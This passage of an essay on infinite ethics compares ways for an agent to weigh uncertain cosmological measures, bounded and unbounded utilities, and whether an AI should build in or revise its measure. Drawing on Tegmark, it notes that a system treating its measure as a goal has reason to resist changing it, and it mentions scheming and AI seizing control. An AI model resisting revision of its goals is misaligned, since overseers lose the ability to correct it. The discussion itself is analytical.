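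An agent with 99 percent credence in the scale-factor proposal and 1 percent in the stationary one calculates

0.99 × (−0.9) + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ +9 billion years.

The agent therefore waits, although it is 99 percent sure that waiting is a serious mistake. A credence of 0.1 percent in the stationary measure would have been enough to make it wait. If the agent also gave one chance in a billion to a proposal with 10^100 years at stake, that proposal would outweigh both of the others.

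The agent can prevent this by putting every proposal on the same bounded scale, where 0 is extinction now and 1 is the civilisation's whole future. It then has to divide the effects by 5 billion for the scale-factor cutoff and by 100 trillion for the stationary measure.

| Proposal | Credence | Effect of waiting, in billions of weighted years | Effect of waiting, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
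| Scale factor, smoothed clock | 99% | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| Stationary | 1% | +1,000 | +0.01 |
| Sum weighted by credence | | +9 | −0.18 |

The agent now refuses to wait, and would change its mind only if it became about 95 percent sure of the stationary measure.

Both ways of calculating require a value judgment, because physics cannot determine how much a year under one proposal is worth relative to a year under the other. Adding up weighted years assumes that a good year lived now is worth the same whichever proposal is right. The scale from 0 to 1 makes that year worth 20,000 times as much if the scale-factor proposal is right, because a future with fewer weighted years has to fill the same range. The result also depends on the scale's end points. If 1 stood for a civilisation that lasted 10^16 years, the gain under the stationary measure would shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001.

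An agent could use a moral parliament to compromise between measures without stating an exchange rate. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines an AI that gives each moral theory seats according to how many people would accept it after reflection. An agent could instead give seats to measures according to its credence in them, and their representatives could trade. If a civilisation set aside 1 percent of its stored energy for a trillion years, the scale-factor side would give up only about 1 percent of what it wants. If computation becomes far more efficient in a colder universe, that reserve could be worth more to the stationary side than everything else. The outcome would still depend on the rules for voting and bargaining, which someone would have to choose.

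### Why unlimited stakes lead to contradictions

An agent might set no common limit on the stakes and let the largest ones decide. In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and utilities are unbounded if, for any outcome, another could be much better. Paul Christiano proves in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* that such preferences are inconsistent under quite weak assumptions.

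For example, imagine a lottery whose prizes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on flourishing galaxies, each prize half as likely as the one before. To an agent that values galaxies in proportion to their number, every prize is worse than an even chance of the next prize or nothing. It should therefore be glad to make all these exchanges:

| Prize | Probability | What the agent gets in exchange |
|---|---|---|
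| 0 galaxies | 1/2 | An even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 galaxy | 1/4 | An even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 galaxies | 1/8 | An even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 galaxies | 1/16 | An even chance of 0 or 27 |
| And so on | | |

After the exchanges, the probability of getting one galaxy is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the probability of getting three is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The probability of getting nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. These are the probabilities the agent started with. It has replaced every prize with something better and ended up with the same lottery, so the lottery is better than itself.

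The proof requires only the endless series of better prizes and two principles. One is that no lottery can be both better and worse than another. The other, dominance, is that replacing every part of a lottery with something better improves the whole. The agent doesn't have to assign numbers to outcomes or be able to compare every pair of them. Christiano notes that Beckstead and Thomas had already made a very similar argument.

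The contradiction is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Let the prizes be worth +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

+0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875, …

If the agent groups the prizes in pairs from the start, every pair has a negative value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If it sets the +0.5 aside and pairs the rest, every group has a positive value, so the same lottery seems better than nothing. As with the lists of happy and unhappy lives, the verdict depends on how the agent arranges the terms. This argument needs only a weaker form of dominance: if every lottery in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture must be better than that outcome too.

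Christiano thinks his own uncertainty about the number of happy people already has the form of such a lottery. A theory on which the universe contains 10^100 times as many people as its rival predicts may be only twenty times less likely, and a theory with a still larger universe may be only slightly less likely than that.

Some readers proposed allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, since the part of spacetime we can affect may hold only a finite amount of information. That would work if we were certain of current physics. Christiano also doubts that it is coherent to limit each decision to finitely many outcomes while allowing infinitely many possible decisions. For example, how parents raise a child influences every choice the child may later face, so if infinitely many choices are possible, the parents' one decision has infinitely many outcomes.

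Other readers wanted to keep unbounded utilities but assign correspondingly low probabilities to enormous stakes. This is plausible for the claim that one person's choice will determine the fate of a vast population, but less so for the claim that a vast population exists, because most people in such a universe could be making ordinary choices, such as what to eat.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to put a limit on utility. He thinks someone who rejects that limit should perhaps stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which would remove P(m) from the rule for choosing between measures.

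### A bounded goal for every computable universe

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy constructs a bounded utility function for an agent that does not know what kind of universe it inhabits. Each possible universe is an endless sequence x of zeros and ones. The Solomonoff measure μ supplies the weights and, as in UDASSA, favours sequences that short programs can produce. The value the agent expects is

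E[U] = ∫ U(x) dμ(x),

where U(x) is the utility of universe x. If U stays between fixed limits, so does this average.

The limits are essential because the expected value would almost always diverge if utility were unbounded and computable. A program of K bits has a weight of about 2^(−K), but the largest number such a program can describe grows faster than any computable function of K.

Kosoy illustrates the construction with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. An agent built to maximise gliders could search any universe for parts that follow the game's rules, such as a simulation on someone's computer, and count the gliders there. A human-friendly agent could similarly look for anything that readily translates into the human picture of people and their emotions, such as biological humans or simulated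 brains.

The agent needs a code to translate between universes and the things it values. If changing one code into another takes K bits, the choice can alter the weights by a factor of up to about 2^K, or about a million for K = 20. When people use the Solomonoff measure only for prediction, evidence eventually corrects such differences. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a reader objected that evidence cannot correct them in the same way when they affect utilities. Kosoy accepts that the choice of Solomonoff measure is as arbitrary as the choice of utility function.

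This construction also penalises delay much less than the scale-factor cutoff does. A program can run the same laws but skip the first n steps, so the distant future of one universe can be the beginning of another sequence. Specifying a typical n takes slightly more than log₂ n bits, so the weight falls only slightly faster than 1/n. A trillion-year wait would reduce the weight by a factor of roughly 100, compared with about 10^75 under the scale-factor cutoff. Kosoy still wants some penalty for remote places and times, because Boltzmann brains would otherwise dominate the result. Another participant agreed that the agent needs a penalty, but saw no strong reason to care more about a remote moment because its date is easy to write down.

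### What a limit costs

Someone who cares without limit cannot stop doing so just because limits make the mathematics easier. Christiano grants this and points to an older comment by someone who loves life "without limit or upper bound". For any finite number of years N, this person would prefer an 80 percent chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001 percent chance of living a googolplex years, to an 80.0001 percent chance of living N years.

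However, a bounded utility function can represent that preference. For example, it could assign less than 100 to every finite life, 99 to a googolplex years, and 101 to endless life. The chance of endless life is then worth at least 80.8, and the chance of N years is worth less than 80.0001. An unbounded function is necessary only for someone who would give up any finite life for a one-in-a-million chance of some longer finite one.

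A more serious problem arises near the limit. Kosoy suggests that T years of life could have a utility of

U(T) = 1 − exp(−T/τ),

where τ sets how quickly extra years lose value. If a civilisation uses this function with τ equal to one billion years, its first 20 billion years bring it within about two billionths of the maximum. Everything it could do in the next 10^14 years would be worth less than that. The function therefore works like a time discount, except that the designer chooses the rate. If the system later discovered that it could last much longer than its designers had imagined, it would have almost no reason to do so.

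A lower limit is even more troubling, because in a universe with enough suffering to bring the agent close to the minimum, torturing another billion people would make almost no difference to the agent.

A limit also doesn't remove the need for a measure. If the agent applies a bounded function to the total value of an infinite universe, that total may already be infinite, in which case the function gives the same result whatever the agent does. The limit has to apply to something finite, such as a weighted average or the value within the agent's reach.

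### Building in a measure

Developers of a superintelligence could choose a measure in advance and make it part of the system's goals. People could then predict roughly what the system would prioritise, and it could not switch to another measure merely because that made its own plans look better. But a wrong choice could be disastrous. If developers had built in the proper-time cutoff before physicists rejected it, the system would give up an entire future to produce something good one second sooner.

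In the discussion of Kosoy's construction, one participant wanted much stronger arguments before anyone made such a measure a fundamental assumption of an AI, because the AI might be unable to correct it by reasoning if it was wrong. Kosoy replied that, unlike human reasoning, an AI would apparently have to rest on some well-defined set of assumptions, so something would inevitably be lost when people handed over control.

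That reply is less persuasive for systems that learn their values from ordinary language. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude with a written constitution, and in a passage rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, the company tells Claude not to adopt a fixed ethical framework. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) gives a more general reason to avoid a single formula. A system with one objective function runs into trouble when it has to pursue several aims that it cannot reduce to one another, and philosophers have proved impossibility theorems about such cases. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly warns that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone can see them.

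### Letting the system revise its measure

A system could instead change its measure as physics improves. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this might go wrong. In his example, a system's goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Its goal is now undefined, and its instructions don't determine what it should do next.

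A goal that depends on a measure could fail in the same way. Defenders of the causal patch think it makes no sense to describe widely separated regions together. If they are right, a goal of making happy lives more common under a global cutoff would not refer to anything.

Tegmark expects only goals stated in purely physical terms to remain well defined, and sees no reason to think that such goals would be good for humans. Even some of these goals can be ambiguous. One of his examples is the fraction of matter in our universe that belongs to a particular kind of organism. The fraction is well defined if "our universe" means only the part we can observe, but in an infinite universe it depends on the order in which we count the matter.

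Tegmark also describes a tension between improving one's picture of the world and keeping one's goals. If the measure is part of the system's goals, the system has a reason to resist changing it, since a future version with another measure would pursue priorities that now seem wrong. If the measure is a belief, the system should revise it as readily as its estimate of the age of the universe. The rule V(a) = Σ P(m) V_m(a) treats the measure as a belief, because new evidence changes P(m).

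Evidence can help only with the physical part of the question, though. If physicists replaced the idea of a cutoff, someone would still have to decide which new concept should take its place in the goal. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suspects there may be no true answer about whether a concept still applies after such a change. That may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using the concept. He therefore wants AIs to extend human concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

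### Leaving the question for later

Carlsmith's practical advice about infinite ethics is to help humanity reach a wise and powerful future and leave these problems to our successors. He does not trust people who have thought about them for a few hours or even years, himself included, to act on startling conclusions. He also thinks people can build AIs that follow instructions and do not seize control without first answering other deep philosophical questions, or even knowing what procedure would answer them. They could then use those AIs to make progress on the questions. He makes an exception for decisions that people might be unable to reverse, such as early policy on settling space. Anthropic similarly writes in *Claude's Constitution* that humanity need not get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

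Even under the scale-factor cutoff, which penalises delay, a civilisation that produced nothing of value for a century would lose only about two parts in 10^8 of its future, so the penalty barely counts against this advice. Suppose the agent divides its credence evenly between the scale-factor and stationary proposals and uses the scale from 0 to 1. Without further research, it would reject the billion-year safety delay. Now suppose a century of research could reveal which proposal was right. If it was the stationary proposal, the agent would accept the safety delay and gain 0.01. The research is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, about 500,000 times the expected loss from spending a century on it. It would also be well worth doing if the agent added up weighted years instead.

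Carlsmith's advice fails under the proper-time cutoff, where even a second of reflection loses too much value. On the scale from 0 to 1, an agent with a credence of one in a million in that cutoff would lose about 10^−6 by delaying a second, far more than it would lose by delaying a century under the scale-factor proposal. The research would still be worthwhile at that credence, but not at a credence above about 0.5 percent. Such a high credence would be hard to justify because the proper-time cutoff conflicts so badly with observation.

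An agent can also wait too long, especially if it does not discount the future. Kosoy describes an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It can always press the button later without losing anything, so it may never press it. An agent that could always learn a little more about measures might likewise never use what it had learned. Kosoy would exclude utility functions that allow this. A deadline would be a simpler solution, and under a measure that discounts the future, the agent would lose more the longer it delayed, which would eventually force a decision anyway.

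It also matters who does the later reflection. Bentham's Bulldog would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, once people have tested them, have strong evidence that they aren't scheming, and know that they will keep revising their values for good reasons. Carlsmith would concentrate first on AIs that follow instructions, and would strengthen the processes by which humans and their institutions make progress. His approach leaves more chances to correct an AI with a mistaken view of infinite ethics, which seems important when nobody can yet recognise the right view.

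Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions. Carl Shulman proposes that developers train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one questions whose answers nobody can check. This could work well for choosing a measure that predicts observations, since some tests are available in cosmology. It is less promising for value weighting, because a system could be excellent at physics and still start from the wrong moral intuitions, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges.

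Leaving a decision to a later civilisation also assumes that it will want to act on the answer. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes this point about norms that advanced civilisations across the cosmos might share. He adds that some reasons for following such norms may depend on uncertainty and disappear as a civilisation learns more. Reasons to compromise between measures could disappear in the same way. While nobody knows which measure is right, people who favour different ones have reason to agree on a fair division of resources, but whoever turned out to be right might later refuse to share.

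Until it knows which measure is right, a civilisation can look for actions that are useful under many measures. Christiano suggests that an agent with very large but bounded stakes should "maximize option value, figure out what's going on, stay sane". For instance, it could send spacecraft to distant galaxies before cosmic expansion put them out of reach, but decide later how to use those galaxies. This would keep most of the benefit of leaving early without committing the galaxies to one measure, provided that the first settlers did not make the choice for everyone else.
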